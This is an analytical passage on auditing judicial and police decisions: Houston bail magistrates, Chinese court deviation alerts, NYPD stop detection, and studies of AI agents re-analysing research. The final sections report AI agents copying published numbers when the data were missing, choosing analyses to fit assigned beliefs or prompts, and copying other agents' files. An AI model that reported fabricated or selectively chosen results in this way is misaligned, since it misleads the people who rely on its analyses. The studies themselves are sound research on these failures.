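Even a perfect prediction would not show that the influence was extraneous. Judges who often cited *Celotex* and *Anderson*, two Supreme Court decisions that make it easier to end a suit before trial, tended to rule against plaintiffs. These judges may hold a stricter view of when a claim deserves a trial, and the law expects judges to form such views. They may also have received more requests to end suits early. Mahari and Lera say their work does not prove that any particular judge is biased, and that a judge's court probably affects both citations and outcomes.

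### Agreement between Houston magistrates

Manchanda and colleagues studied bail hearings in Harris County, looking for decisions that no simple model could explain. They also compared the 21 magistrates with one another by matching each case with two similar ones, one from the same magistrate and one from a different magistrate. A given magistrate made the same decision in similar cases 76 percent of the time, but two magistrates agreed only about 55 percent of the time, which the researchers describe as close to random guessing.

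Before making this comparison, the researchers removed the unexplainable decisions, about 18 percent of the total. This makes magistrates look more consistent with themselves and can make them look less consistent with each other. Suppose two magistrates each toss a coin in ten identical cases. The first releases six defendants and the second releases four. A model of the first magistrate predicts release and a model of the second predicts refusal, so the auditor discards four decisions by each as unexplainable. That leaves six releases by the first magistrate and six refusals by the second. Both now seem perfectly consistent and appear to disagree about everything, though neither was following a rule. The researchers removed a smaller share of decisions than in this example, so the effect was probably smaller too.

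Random guessing is also too low a baseline, because magistrates refused a personal bond in 82.5 percent of cases. Someone who refused that share of defendants at random would make the same decision in two cases 71 percent of the time (0.825² + 0.175²), so the 76 percent isn't impressive. Two such people would also agree 71 percent of the time, so the 55 percent probably reflects large differences in how often magistrates refuse.

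Those differences may come partly from the cases each magistrate hears. The researchers trained a program to guess the magistrate from the facts of a case, and it was right 12.69 percent of the time, compared with 4.76 percent by chance. Magistrates differed in how many of their defendants were poor, faced certain charges or had immigration holds. Hearings run day and night, so magistrates on different shifts may see different kinds of arrests. The researchers note that most of their strongest rules for predicting disagreement use these features.

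In the models, magistrates also appear to weigh facts differently. Age was an important predictor for all 21, and being African American was among the 15 most important predictors for 12 of them. This is a good reason to examine those 12 more closely, but race may be a proxy for something missing from the data. To test directly whether race affects their decisions, the county could run a noise audit in which all 21 magistrates judge the same old files, with some of the defendants' races changed at random.

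## Systems that flag single decisions in Chinese courts and New York policing

Comparing judges takes hundreds of decisions from each, but some software flags single decisions for review. In parts of China, court software raises an alert if a judge's draft decision differs too much from past cases. In New York, researchers trained models to find police recordings of unreported stops. They could measure how often the models were right because experts had already reviewed the same encounters. Nobody seems to have published a similar check of the Chinese alerts.

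### How a deviation alert works

The high court of Jiangsu province runs one such system. According to *China* (2025), a University of Oxford overview of AI in the country's criminal justice system, the software reads the case file, predicts a sentence and calculates a "deviance ratio" from the predicted and actual sentences. It issues a warning if the ratio exceeds a fixed threshold. The overview does not give the formula or the threshold.

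These systems depend heavily on which past cases count as similar. In some courts, a judge with a drunk-driving case selects factors such as the blood alcohol level and the damage caused, and the software shows the average sentence in past cases that match. If the list has no entry for a driver who was rushing a sick child to hospital, the software will compare that driver with people going home from a bar. Luo reports in *Algorithmic Control and Judicial Conformity*, which draws on fieldwork and court documents, that the courts' internal authorities, rather than the law, often determine what "similar" means.

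Luo writes that after an alert, the judge must justify the deviation to the court's leaders before going ahead. *Automating Intervention in Chinese Justice* (Papagianneas, 2023) describes the formal rules. Since 2015, court leaders have had to supervise four types of sensitive case, including cases that may conflict with an earlier decision of the same court or a higher one. A leader may read the file, attend the hearing, ask the judge to reconsider, or refer the case to a meeting of judges or the court's adjudication committee. Leaders may not change the ruling themselves, and the advice from these meetings is supposed to be non-binding and on the record.

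In the city of Yibin, the software sends such cases to a leader and logs any failure to respond. In practice, judges may find the advice hard to refuse, because court leaders have a large say in their careers. Papagianneas cites research in which leaders avoided recording their interventions, even lawful ones.

There seems to be no national count of courts that use deviation alerts, so their spread in 2026 is hard to judge. Ferrari, Narang and Chien (2025) describe a "far-reaching" adoption of automation and AI in Chinese courts, including a national system for finding similar cases. Papagianneas lists supervision platforms in Hebei, Zhejiang, Beijing and Xiamen. The Oxford overview names at least seven places with criminal case software like Shanghai's, which recommends sentences, but it also says that courts are unevenly equipped. *AI helped Shenzhen judges handle cases 50% faster* (Zheng,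 2026) reports that dozens more cities will adopt Shenzhen's AI system, but that shows the spread of court AI in general, not of alerts.

There also seem to be no published figures on how often an alert is right, although an official plan set a target of at least 90 percent accuracy by 2025 for software that helps judges handle cases. Courts mostly publish figures on speed. Shenzhen's judges, for example, handled an average of 744 cases each in 2025, 249 more than the year before.

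### What distance from the average can show

Suppose a court's software raises an alert whenever a draft sentence is more than 30 percent above or below the average for similar cases. The table shows five hypothetical theft cases.

| Case | Proper sentence (months) | Average in similar cases (months) | Judge's draft (months) | Difference from average | Alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary theft | 12 | 12 | 12 | None | No |
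| Theft of medicine for a sick child | 6 | 12 | 6 | 50 percent | Yes |
| Ordinary theft by a friend of the judge | 12 | 12 | 6 | 50 percent | Yes |
| Theft by a migrant worker, judge follows local habit | 12 | 18 | 18 | None | No |
| Theft by a migrant worker, judge ignores local habit | 12 | 18 | 12 | 33 percent | Yes |

The software cannot distinguish the merciful judge from the corrupt one, because both draft sentences are six months shorter than average. If 1,000 drafts include 50 unusual cases like the stolen medicine and 10 favours to friends, and only these trigger alerts, five out of six alerts will be for proper sentences.

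The last two rows are more worrying. Most judges in this court add six months when the thief is a migrant worker, although the law gives that no weight. The software learned this pattern from past judgments, so it accepts the improper sentence and flags the proper one.

Alerts can also distort the evidence needed to check them. The judge in the medicine case could avoid the alert by raising the sentence to nine months, and that sentence would then join the archive of past cases. If many judges did this, drafts would move closer to the predictions each year. The court could report that its judges had become more consistent and its software more accurate, even if the sentences had become less just.

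A pattern across many of a judge's cases is better evidence than one unusual sentence. Wu Yuhao (2021), in *量刑自由裁量权的边界* ("The Limits of Sentencing Discretion"), studied nearly 50,000 Beijing judgments for theft, fraud, robbery, intentional injury and traffic offences. Which judge heard the case explained 5 to 11 percent of the differences in sentences. Most judges stayed close to what Wu Yuhao calls collective experience. A few departed far from it, and fewer still did so for several offences. Wu Yuhao proposes that courts concentrate on that last group. French law would forbid comparing individual judges in this way.

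This is considerably better than flagging single drafts. If judges receive similar mixes of cases, unusual cases should largely balance out over a big caseload, and are unlikely to explain why one judge is harsh on theft, fraud and robbery alike. But the method still uses the judges' average as the standard, so it would miss a shared habit of punishing migrant workers more.

### Consistency and political supervision

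Officials justify these systems first by citing the caseload and the risk of unequal treatment. Chinese courts took in about 37.5 million cases in 2025, 10.8 percent more than in 2024, according to the Supreme People's Court's annual work report, *最高人民法院工作报告* (2026). The court's official opinion on AI in courts, *关于规范和加强人工智能司法应用的意见* (2022), lists less clerical work, honest justice and better court management among its goals.

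Inconsistency became a bigger concern after reforms in the 2010s. Court leaders used to approve judges' drafts, which led to corruption and unlawful interference. The reforms took that power away, but Papagianneas cites research that found rulings became less consistent as judges gained independence. The high court of Jiangxi province argued that different outcomes in similar cases endangered its credibility. Its platform also records what court leaders do, which should make it harder for them to pressure a judge in secret.

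Critics see the same platforms as tools of political control. The four types of supervised case also include group disputes that may affect social stability, and Papagianneas argues that automatic detection helps leaders find such cases and align the outcomes with the party's priorities. A system that corrects some extraneous influences could therefore introduce another if political pressure changes rulings in ways the law does not provide for.

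Luo argues that alerts create a presumption against independent reasoning, because judges start from the recommended outcome and then look for precedents to support it. Fan Chuanming (2025), in *审判管理的运行体系和制度逻辑* ("The Operation and Logic of Trial Management"), is more sympathetic and accepts that courts have good reasons to supervise judges who have gained more power. But Fan warns that such management may replace coherent legal principle with consistent policy, and may make the trial hearing matter less.

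The evidence for both sides is limited. Papagianneas worked mainly from official reports, which describe how courts want the platforms to operate. According to Jiangxi's own report, some local courts made little use of its platform. Luo's fieldwork is closer to daily practice, but the article does not give the number of courts or judges covered.

Liu Guixiang, a judge on the Supreme People's Court, said in 2025 that AI only assists judges and that humans must make the final decisions (Yoo, 2025, *Chinese Supreme Court judge says AI efficient in assisting courts*). He also warned of bias and a lack of transparency. His account is compatible with Luo's, because a judge who is free to ignore an alert may still find it safer to comply.

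### Searching New York's police recordings

In 2013, a federal court found New York City's stop-and-frisk practices unconstitutional and appointed a monitor to oversee reforms. Officers may question people without detaining them, but the encounter becomes a stop if a reasonable person would not feel free to leave. The officer then needs reasonable suspicion of a crime and must file a report. Failing to report a stop breaks a rule, so searching for unreported stops is an audit for errors rather than extraneous influences.

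New York police officers recorded about 4.7 million videos of investigative encounters in 2023, while the monitor's team reviews about 575 encounters a quarter. For the *Stanford Study of NYPD Stop and Frisk Practices* (2026), researchers trained models to find the recordings most worth reviewing. They used 2,858 encounters that experts had already classified. Retired judges had reviewed 1,702 of them for an earlier study. The monitor's team had reviewed the other 1,156, all of which officers had labelled as questioning without a stop.

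The researchers transcribed the audio automatically and counted words and short phrases. Their main model gave each phrase a weight, combined the weights into a score and converted the score into a probability that the encounter was a stop. Phrases such as "put your hands" and "we stopped you" raised the score. The researchers trained the model on four-fifths of the encounters and tested it on the rest, repeating this five times so that every encounter was tested once. Two small language models did no better than this model.

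The table shows the main model's accuracy on equal numbers of each kind of encounter, so guessing would be right half the time.

| Task | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Tell correctly recorded stops from lesser encounters | 91.0 percent |
| Find unreported stops among encounters that officers recorded as lesser ones | 72.9 percent |
| Tell stops from lesser encounters in both samples together | 81.7 percent |
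| Tell unconstitutional stops from constitutional ones | 71.6 percent |

The 81.7 percent figure may overstate the model's ability. About 75 percent of the encounters reviewed by the retired judges were stops, compared with about 20 percent of those reviewed by the monitor's team. A model that recognised which sample a transcript came from and guessed the more common outcome in that sample would be right more than three-quarters of the time. The transcripts could reveal their sample, since the two samples cover different periods and professional transcribers corrected some of the text in only one of them.

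The same problem affects the study's evidence on transcription. The automatic transcripts got about 31 of every 100 words wrong and often mixed up the speakers. The model was right 87.6 percent of the time on the 341 corrected transcripts and 81.2 percent on the uncorrected ones, and the researchers conclude that better transcription is a promising way to improve the model. That may be true, but all the corrected transcripts came from the retired judges' sample, which was probably easier to classify.

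The 72.9 percent figure is the most relevant to an audit, but it comes from a single sample with only 216 unreported stops, so the margin of error is about 4 percentage points either way. The figure also makes the model sound more useful than it would be in practice, because unreported stops are rare. Suppose 30 of 1,000 encounters include an unreported stop, and the model classifies 72.9 percent of encounters correctly whether or not they include one. It would flag 22 of those 30 encounters, but also 263 of the other 970, so only about 8 percent of its flags would be correct.

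### The gain over random review

Ranking the recordings by probability works better than flagging everything above a fixed cutoff, because reviewers can start at the top and stop when they run out of time. The researchers simulated this on the 1,156 encounters that the monitor's team had reviewed. The 300 with the highest probabilities included about 109 unreported stops (36.3 percent), whereas a random 300 would have included about 56 (18.7 percent, the rate in the whole sample).

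This is the study's best evidence that the models are useful. All the recordings came from one sample, so the model could not improve its ranking by telling two samples apart, and it had not trained on the recordings it ranked. But the other 856 recordings contained half of the unreported stops. The researchers suggest that some of these stops depended on things a transcript leaves out, such as several officers surrounding a person.

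The study's projection for the whole city is much weaker because it applies a share of unreported stops to all recordings. It projects that the top 3 percent of recordings, or 5,490 a month, might consist almost entirely of unreported stops. The 3 percent comes from 7 of the 216 unreported stops in the sample, but those 7 are only 0.6 percent of the sample's 1,156 recordings. At that rate, the monthly figure would be about 1,100.

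Even that is optimistic, because it assumes that unreported stops are as common across the city's recordings as in this sample. CUNY ISLG's *An Examination of NYPD Stop and Frisk Practices* (2025), the earlier study by a research institute at the City University of New York, found them in 19 of 622 lesser encounters, or 3 percent. At that rate, for the top 3 percent to consist entirely of unreported stops, the model would have to find nearly all of them and make hardly any mistakes.

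In a June 2026 article for Vital City, two of the researchers instead wrote that the top 1 percent of recordings would probably reveal thousands of unreported stops a month. One percent of the 183,000 monthly recordings in the Stanford study is 1,830, so the total would be fewer than 2,000 even if every one of them showed an unreported stop.

The researchers recommend that random reviews continue. If the monitor's team had switched from random review to the top 300 recordings, the share of unreported stops would have appeared to double with no change in officers' behavior. Only a random sample can show whether reporting is improving, and it can also show whether officers have merely learned to avoid the phrases that raise a recording's score.

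### Experts as the standard

The New York models are easier to validate mainly because the standard comes from outside the police. Of the 1,178 reported stops in the CUNY ISLG study, police supervisors had found that officers lacked reasonable suspicion in 11, while the retired judges found the same problem in 117. A model trained on the supervisors' conclusions would have learned that almost every stop was justified. Chinese software that learns from past sentences has a similar weakness, because it judges the courts against their own behaviour.

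The New York question is also easier to answer from the record than the Chinese one. A reviewer can watch a video and decide whether the person was free to leave, but a judge's reasons for a light sentence may not be in the file. False alarms are also more serious in China, because an alert arrives before the ruling is final and may change it, while in New York it takes up some of a reviewer's time. A Chinese court could still run a comparable test by asking outside experts to assess a random mix of flagged and unflagged drafts without telling them which were flagged.

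The expert labels also have limits. Two retired judges reviewed each encounter, and a third reviewed it if they disagreed about its type or whether it was lawful. A third review was needed for 8 percent of the people in lesser encounters and 25 percent of those in encounters that officers had recorded as stops. The judges still reached no consensus on the constitutionality of 7 percent of stops, and they lacked enough information to decide another 2 percent.

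The judges also saw the police reports, and CUNY ISLG acknowledges that an officer's written account may affect a judge's view of a stop. This could lead judges to label some unlawful stops as lawful, and a model trained on those labels would copy the mistake. Neither the judges nor the models can assess stops that officers neither recorded nor reported, because those stops have no labels.

### Influences that no reviewer can see

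The New York method needs examples that an expert can label one at a time. Nobody can tell from a single parole refusal that the judge was tired, so nobody could label the examples needed to train a model to recognise fatigue.

Experts can help less directly by labelling decisions as right or wrong, so that an auditor can test whether the wrong ones cluster in the afternoon or among one group of people. CUNY ISLG tried this for race, and the result was inconclusive. The analysis included only 167 people who were neither Black nor Hispanic, and after weighting to make the circumstances of the stops comparable, they provided about as much information as 50 people. The study could have reliably detected a difference only if Black people had experienced unconstitutional treatment at least twice as often as this group.

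A model could enlarge the sample by extending the experts' labels to thousands of other recordings. The Stanford researchers partly did this with their model of unconstitutional stops. Among unreported stops, the estimated probability that a stop was unconstitutional was 22 percentage points higher for Black people than for white people and other groups, after controlling for sex, borough and local crime. For Hispanic people, the difference was 17 points.

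These figures measure how closely the language resembles that of stops the judges found unconstitutional, so they don't establish that more of the stops were unconstitutional. If the transcription or the model makes more mistakes with some groups' speech, those errors could create a gap, as they could in the Indian court records. The researchers checked for one version of this problem by training a model only on encounters with Black people, and the differences fell to 15 and 12.5 points. Because differences remained, it is less likely that the model was simply associating Black people's speech with unlawful stops. But the check does not show that the model is equally accurate for every group, which would require expert labels for enough recordings from each.

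Even a perfect version of this method would miss some extraneous influences, because they don't lead to decisions that an expert would call wrong. Suppose an officer has reasonable suspicion about two people, one Black and one white, but has time to stop only one. If the officer always chooses the Black person in such cases, every stop is lawful, and a reviewer who watches the recordings will approve them all.

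## AI agents as the analysts

To detect an influence such as fatigue, an auditor has to compare many decisions statistically. AI agents can now write the code and run the comparison in minutes. Before relying on them, the auditor needs to know whether they carry out a given analysis correctly and how they choose when several analyses are defensible. Researchers have tested both, mostly on published social science and with models that have since been replaced by stronger ones.

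### Repeating published analyses

People also sometimes fail to reproduce a published analysis. In *Reproducibility and Robustness of Economics and Political Science Research*, Brodeur, Mcmanus and colleagues (2026) report that teams of researchers re-analysed 110 recent articles from leading journals. Using the original data and code, the teams reproduced the published results 85 percent of the time. In the other cases, data or code was missing, or the code failed or gave different results. The teams then made reasonable changes to the analyses, and 72 percent of the statistically significant estimates stayed significant in the same direction. The teams spent an average of 13 working days on each article.

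*AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues, 2026) tested two agents on SocSci-Repro-Bench, a set of 221 tasks from 54 papers. The agents were Anthropic's Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, and OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.3-Codex. They received each paper's data and code without its title or authors, and had to produce specific results. Ten tasks were impossible because data or code was missing, and the right answer was to report that. The researchers then repeated the test with the published paper included, and again with the paper and a prompt that encouraged the agents to look for results close to the published ones.

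| What the agent received | Claude Code, all tasks | Codex, all tasks | Claude Code, impossible tasks | Codex, impossible tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data and code | 93.4 percent | 62.1 percent | 100 percent | 100 percent |
| Data, code and paper | 94.5 percent | 65.4 percent | 63.3 percent | 90 percent |
| Data, code, paper and leading prompt | 94.1 percent | 74.1 percent | 70 percent | 60 percent |

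Claude Code's 93.4 percent is not comparable with the human teams' 85 percent. Apart from the impossible tasks, the benchmark includes only results that people had already reproduced three times, so the score depends on the agent's ability. The human teams' figure mostly reflects the state of the published files. Codex did worse partly because it often gave up when it ran into minor problems, such as a missing software package or a file path that existed only on the original author's computer.

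The impossible tasks matter more for an audit because once the agents could read the paper, they sometimes copied its numbers instead of reporting that the data were missing. Alizadeh and colleagues attribute part of this to the leading prompt. The Codex results fit that explanation, but Claude Code did no worse with the prompt than with the paper alone. These percentages are rough, since there were only ten tasks with three attempts at each. Still, an auditor who wants an independent check has good reason to keep the published results away from the agent.

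*Scaling Reproducibility* (Xu and Yang, 2026) covers a larger set of 384 articles from three political science journals. In its system, Claude directs the work and fixes technical problems, while ordinary programs do all the calculations. No files were available for 109 articles, and restricted data blocked another 24. For 237 of the remaining 251 (94.4 percent), the system reproduced every coefficient in the main regression tables, usually in under ten minutes per article. Xu and Yang estimate that 80 percent of all articles published since the journals adopted their data-sharing rules are fully reproducible, close to the human teams' 85 percent.

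This kind of check establishes only that the code produces the published numbers, so the asylum study would have passed it despite its errors.

### Rebuilding an analysis without its code

An agent that writes its own code from a description of the method will not automatically repeat the original programmer's mistakes. Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026), in *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, tested this on 48 papers that people had already verified. The agents received the data, a description of the method and empty results tables, but not the paper or its code. They used GPT-5.4, GPT-5.3 Codex, Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5 in several kinds of agent software.

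Depending on the agent, 75 to 91 percent of the rebuilt coefficients had the same sign as the original. Always guessing positive would have been right 68 percent of the time. For the best agent, GPT-5.4 in the open-source program OpenCode, more than 80 percent of the coefficients were within 1.96 standard errors of the original, using the original standard errors. These figures exclude coefficients that the agents failed to produce, and the best agent failed to produce 14 percent.

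Many failures came from details the papers left out. One paper did not explain how its data recorded party membership, so one agent assumed code 100 meant Democrats, when the right code was 200. Court files contain similar ambiguities, such as a date column that could refer to the hearing or to the paperwork.

The agents' results also varied between runs. When Kohler and colleagues ran two of the agents three times on the same papers, results differed by more than 1.96 times the original standard error in 25 to 32 percent of the comparisons between runs. The overall grades for each table were more stable. A single run may therefore be enough to check whether a published table is roughly right, but not to estimate the size of an effect.

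Newer models have not removed these problems. In *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences*, Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.7 a claim, the paper and the data from each of 180 studies. It produced a usable estimate for 169 of them and reached the original conclusion in 80 percent of those. However, its estimate was within 0.05 of the original effect size (Cohen's d) in only 24 percent. The figures for GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.1 were 34 and 31 percent.

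For 82 of the studies, Holtdirk and colleagues could compare Claude with people who had re-analysed the same data. Claude agreed with the original conclusion in 95 percent of these studies and the people in 83 percent. This doesn't show that Claude is the better analyst, because the people were free to choose their own approach and some of the original conclusions may have been wrong. Claude's effect sizes had a correlation of 0.46 with the published ones but only 0.11 with the human re-analysts'. High agreement also doesn't show whether Claude would have disagreed with a paper that was wrong, which an auditor would want to know.

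### Searching for errors

*AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of error detection, though it used older technology. The study randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams at events in 2024. Some teams worked without AI, some used ChatGPT as an assistant, and some let ChatGPT lead with little human input. Each team had seven hours to reproduce results from a published study, search it for coding errors and propose further checks. The organisers included studies in which they had already found errors that were not yet public, such as wrongly merged datasets and badly defined variables.

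Teams without AI reproduced the results 94 percent of the time, AI-assisted teams 91 percent and AI-led teams 37 percent. The 37 percent is out of date as a measure of what AI can do alone, since those teams used a 2024 chatbot and agents now run and repair code by themselves. The comparison between the first two groups may be less outdated. They reproduced results at about the same rate, but the teams without AI found significantly more major coding errors. People may search less carefully when a program is helping them, and a better program would not necessarily change that.

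Recent agents can catch serious mistakes in each other's work. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, built a system in which one agent reviews another's code. Across re-analyses of ten papers, the reviewers reported five errors that would have made the results untrustworthy and about 40 other major problems. In one case, an agent had built a placebo test that the real effect could influence, which defeats the purpose of the test. The reviewing agent noticed this before any person did. But nobody had counted the errors in advance, so the number the reviewers missed is unknown.

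Agents seem better at noticing a discrepancy than at explaining it. When Kohler and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to explain why rebuilt results differed from the originals, human checkers agreed that 49 of 53 reported differences between the two sets of code were meaningful, but confirmed the model's explanation of the cause for only 33 of those. Auditors need the correct explanation to tell whether the fault lies with the judge, the clerk or the data.

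### Opposite conclusions from the same data

An agent that makes no coding errors still has to choose an analysis. The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken called the many choices open to a researcher a "garden of forking paths". *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026) tested whether an agent's assigned beliefs affect which analysis it chooses.

The study used four disputed questions: whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state, whether coffee is good for health, whether social media harms teenagers' mental health, and whether a certain balance of gut bacteria affects body weight. For each question, 20 agents received a prompt describing them as scientists who held one view, and 20 received a prompt describing them as scientists who held the opposite view. All 40 had the same data and were told to analyse it rigorously, but none was told to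 reach a particular result.

Each agent, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, worked in ten rounds of ten analyses, using the results of each round to plan the next. It then chose one of the 100 analyses to report. A full run took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68.

On immigration, the two groups of agents tended to reach opposite conclusions. Each agent estimated how much support for welfare programmes changes when immigrants' share of the population rises by one point, and the two groups' average estimates differed by 2.0 percentage points. In an earlier study, 42 human research teams used the same survey data, and teams with opposing views on immigration differed by 2.8 points. The agents' beliefs also affected their results on the other three questions.

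Miao and colleagues then shuffled the immigration figures among countries and years, which removed any systematic link with attitudes to welfare. In this placebo test of the analyst, the agents should have found no effect, but those with opposite beliefs still reported opposite effects. The gap was 0.8 points, about 40 percent of the original. Shuffled data still contain chance patterns, and 100 attempts give an agent many opportunities to find one that fits its belief.

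Because the agents kept records of every analysis, the researchers could see how the gap developed. In the first round, agents with opposite beliefs got almost the same results. The gap widened as they decided what to try next, and again when they chose which analysis to report. For example, two agents found similar negative links between immigration and welfare support in their early regressions. The agent with anti-immigration views treated this as evidence for its position. The other decided that differences between countries were probably distorting the result and planned to add fixed effects. Both reactions are reasonable, but looking for confounding only after an unwelcome result biases the conclusion.

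Most of the final reports passed review. A different model, GPT-5.4, checked them for methodological errors serious enough to make the estimate untrustworthy, and passed 137 of 160 (86 percent). Human experts reviewed 40 of the reports, with three experts on each, and a majority passed 31 (78 percent). The pass rates did not differ significantly between the two sides of any question.

This shows that a report can look sound even when its author has selected it from 100 alternatives, but it is weaker evidence that the analyses were sound. The reviewers saw a summary of each method, not the code, and another agent had already repaired some of the statistics. The AI reviewer agreed with the human majority on only 28 of the 40 reports (70 percent). If it passed 86 percent of those 40, unrelated verdicts would agree about as often by chance (0.86 × 0.78 + 0.14 × 0.22 = 0.70).

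### The m-value

A p-value treats the analysis as fixed and the data as one of many samples that might have turned up. Miao and colleagues propose a counterpart, the m-value, which treats the data as fixed and the analysis as one of many that a researcher might have run. (The "m" stands for "multiverse", a common term for the full set of reasonable analyses.) For a reported result t, the definition is:

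m = 2 × the smaller of these two shares: acceptable analyses with a result of t or lower, and acceptable analyses with a result of t or higher

An m-value near 1 means the result is typical of what other analysts would find, and one below 0.05 means it is among the most extreme 5 percent. If researchers picked their analyses at random from the acceptable ones, about 5 percent of reports would have an m-value below 0.05.

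The researchers collected every analysis that the agents had run on the immigration question, including those of 20 further agents with no assigned belief. An AI reviewer removed the analyses with serious errors, which left 4,392 of about 6,000. The researchers estimated the m-value of a published result by counting how many of the remaining analyses had results at least as extreme in the same direction. The whole collection cost about $100.

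One human team, for example, had reported a strongly negative effect, 12.2 standard errors below zero. The result's m-value was 0.03, which here is twice the share of the agents' analyses that gave a result that low or lower. That share was therefore about 1.5 percent, or roughly 66 of the 4,392 analyses. Few other ways of analysing the data would have produced this result, even though its p-value is practically nil, which makes the finding look overwhelming by the usual standard.

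Of the human teams' 897 reported analyses, 13.5 percent had an m-value below 0.05. Miao and colleagues consider this consistent with substantial selective reporting. It could also mean that people know methods the agents don't use, since about a fifth of the human analyses used a type of model that never appeared among the agents'. Rebuilding the collection with GPT-5.4 led to the same conclusion about 93 percent of the human analyses, so the result did not depend much on the choice of agent.

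An m-value measures how typical a result is, not whether it is true. Suppose that in the invented court where the clerk lists weak cases last, the strength of an application can only be inferred from several columns of the file. Agents run 1,000 analyses, and 980 of them ignore strength and find that the grant rate falls by about 20 points in the afternoon. The other 20 infer strength from those columns and correctly find no fall. A report of no fall would have an m-value of 2 × 0.02, or 0.04, and would look suspicious, while a report of a 20-point fall could have an m-value close to 1.

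### Steering an agent with a prompt

In an earlier experiment, beliefs alone mattered much less. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) reports 4,946 analyses run with two Claude models (Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5) and two Qwen models. One of its three datasets comes from an audit of whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Of the 29 human teams that analysed it, 20 found significant evidence of bias.

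Telling some agents that the hypothesis was plausible and others that it was probably false changed their conclusions only modestly. Prompting agents to search for the most supportive analysis had a much larger effect. The share of agents that supported the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher with the most aggressive prompt than with the most sceptical one, depending on the dataset.

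The two studies conflict less than they first appear to. Miao and colleagues describe their prompts as stating only a belief, but the immigration prompts also told agents that they approached empirical analysis from that perspective, and the instructions for every round began with a reminder of it. Their agents also had to run 100 analyses and choose one. In the first round, before any search, beliefs made almost no difference, which fits what Bertran and colleagues found. A long search followed by a free choice seems to turn a mild preference into a different conclusion, though neither study tested this directly.

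A reviewer who can read the full record of an agent's work is more likely to catch a search for supporting results. In the study by Bertran and colleagues, an AI auditor read each agent's full transcript, including its code and intermediate results. It rejected 21 to 23 percent of analyses under the sceptical, neutral and optimistic prompts, but 53 and 57 percent under the two that encouraged such a search. The audit reduced the effect of the prompts but did not eliminate it. Anyone who commissions an AI audit should therefore keep the prompts, the discarded analyses and the final report.

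### Agreement through habit and imitation

Gao and Xiao gave 150 AI agents, 100 running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 50 running Claude Opus 4.6, the same ten years of stock market records and asked them to test six hypotheses. The agents often disagreed because they had measured different things. For example, when testing whether trading volume had grown, agents that measured it in dollars found a typical rise of 6.1 percent a year, while those that counted shares found a fall of 4.6 percent.

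The agents sometimes agreed because they shared a habit. All 150 estimated a trend with the same basic type of regression. In an earlier study with similar questions, 58 percent of human teams used a method based on relative changes, which no agent tried. The wording of the instructions may explain part of this difference. Habits also varied between models. To measure market efficiency, every Opus agent used one statistic and 87 percent of Sonnet agents used another. When the researchers repeated the first stage with 35 of OpenAI's Codex agents, 34 measured volume in shares, compared with 60 of the 150 Claude agents. This choice reverses the answer, but an auditor using only Codex agents would have seen almost no disagreement about it.

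The researchers then tried to get the Claude agents' results to agree more closely. After receiving written reviews from other AI agents, 42 percent of the agents changed a measure, but the spread of results stayed about the same. Each agent then read the five highest-rated reports, and the spread shrank by 80 to 99 percent within some groups of methods. Much of this convergence was imitation. On trading volume, 87 percent of the agents who had measured it in dollars switched to shares, while 68 percent of those who had used shares switched to dollars. In trial runs, before the researchers isolated the agents from one another, some found and copied other agents' files.

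Gao and Xiao concluded that an auditor should list the possible analyses instead of relying on many agents to find them by chance. In their system, one agent lists every choice an analyst could make with a paper's data. Before anyone has seen a result, a second agent decides which options are valid and how to measure statistical uncertainty. A fixed program then runs combinations of the main choices. They applied the system to ten papers from a management journal, which typically cost $56 per paper.

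The published conclusions held up much less often than in the human re-analyses. In six of the ten papers, fewer than 20 percent of the alternative analyses gave a significant result in the published direction. In the human re-analyses, 72 percent of significant estimates survived the teams' changes. The two figures are not strictly comparable, since the papers differ and the second agent often required a stricter test of significance. In three papers, that agent rated the published main choice as invalid. The system makes the choices visible, but it leaves much to the second agent's judgment.

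### Agents and the parole and asylum records

None of these experiments gave agents the parole or asylum data, so we can only infer how they would have handled those disputes. The table lists some of the choices they would face and whether the issue would be apparent from the researchers' own file.

| Dispute | Choice | Would the file reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Parole | Count postponed rulings as refusals or leave them out | Only if it marks postponements separately |
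| Parole | Keep or drop the last rulings of each session | Yes |
| Parole | Include the cases that both sides had already agreed on | No, the researchers had left them out |
| Parole | Adjust for whether the prisoner had a lawyer | Only if it has a column for lawyers |
| Asylum | Drop cases without pollution readings or keep them | Yes |
| Asylum | Include or exclude Chinese applicants | Yes |
| Asylum | Count withdrawn claims as denials or leave them out | No, it did not record how each case ended |
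| Asylum | Use the date of the hearing or of completion | No, it had only completion dates |

Agents would be most useful for examining the choices that the file reveals. Leaving out Chinese applicants more than doubled the estimated effect of heat on asylum grants. If only a few agents out of a hundred made that choice, the larger estimate would have a low m-value, and readers would know to ask why the researchers left those applicants out. The same approach would show how much of the fall in parole grants depends on where the plot of each session stops.

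Agreement among the agents would be evidence that a finding does not depend on such choices, but it would be very little help in detecting problems hidden in the data file. A hundred agents working from the published asylum file would all have repeated its mistakes about dates and withdrawn claims, as the study's own robustness tests did.

Unanimity among agents can even be a sign that they are wrong. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that a court file has a hidden flaw that leads every agent to the same wrong conclusion, and that on sound files each agent independently has an 80 percent chance of being right. Ten agents will then all be right on only 11 percent of sound files (0.8¹⁰), so the chance that all ten agree is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.107, or 0.286. When they do agree, there is a 70 percent chance (0.2/0.286) that they are all wrong. If each agent were right on 99 percent of sound files,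 that chance would fall to 22 percent, but even perfect accuracy on sound files would not bring it below 20 percent.

Using models from several companies would reduce the influence of any one model's biases, but would not fix errors in the data they all share. Giving the agents different records would help more. One group could use the published data and another the court's own database, with no contact between them. If the two groups counted different numbers of asylum decisions, the auditor would have a reason to find out what the extra cases were.

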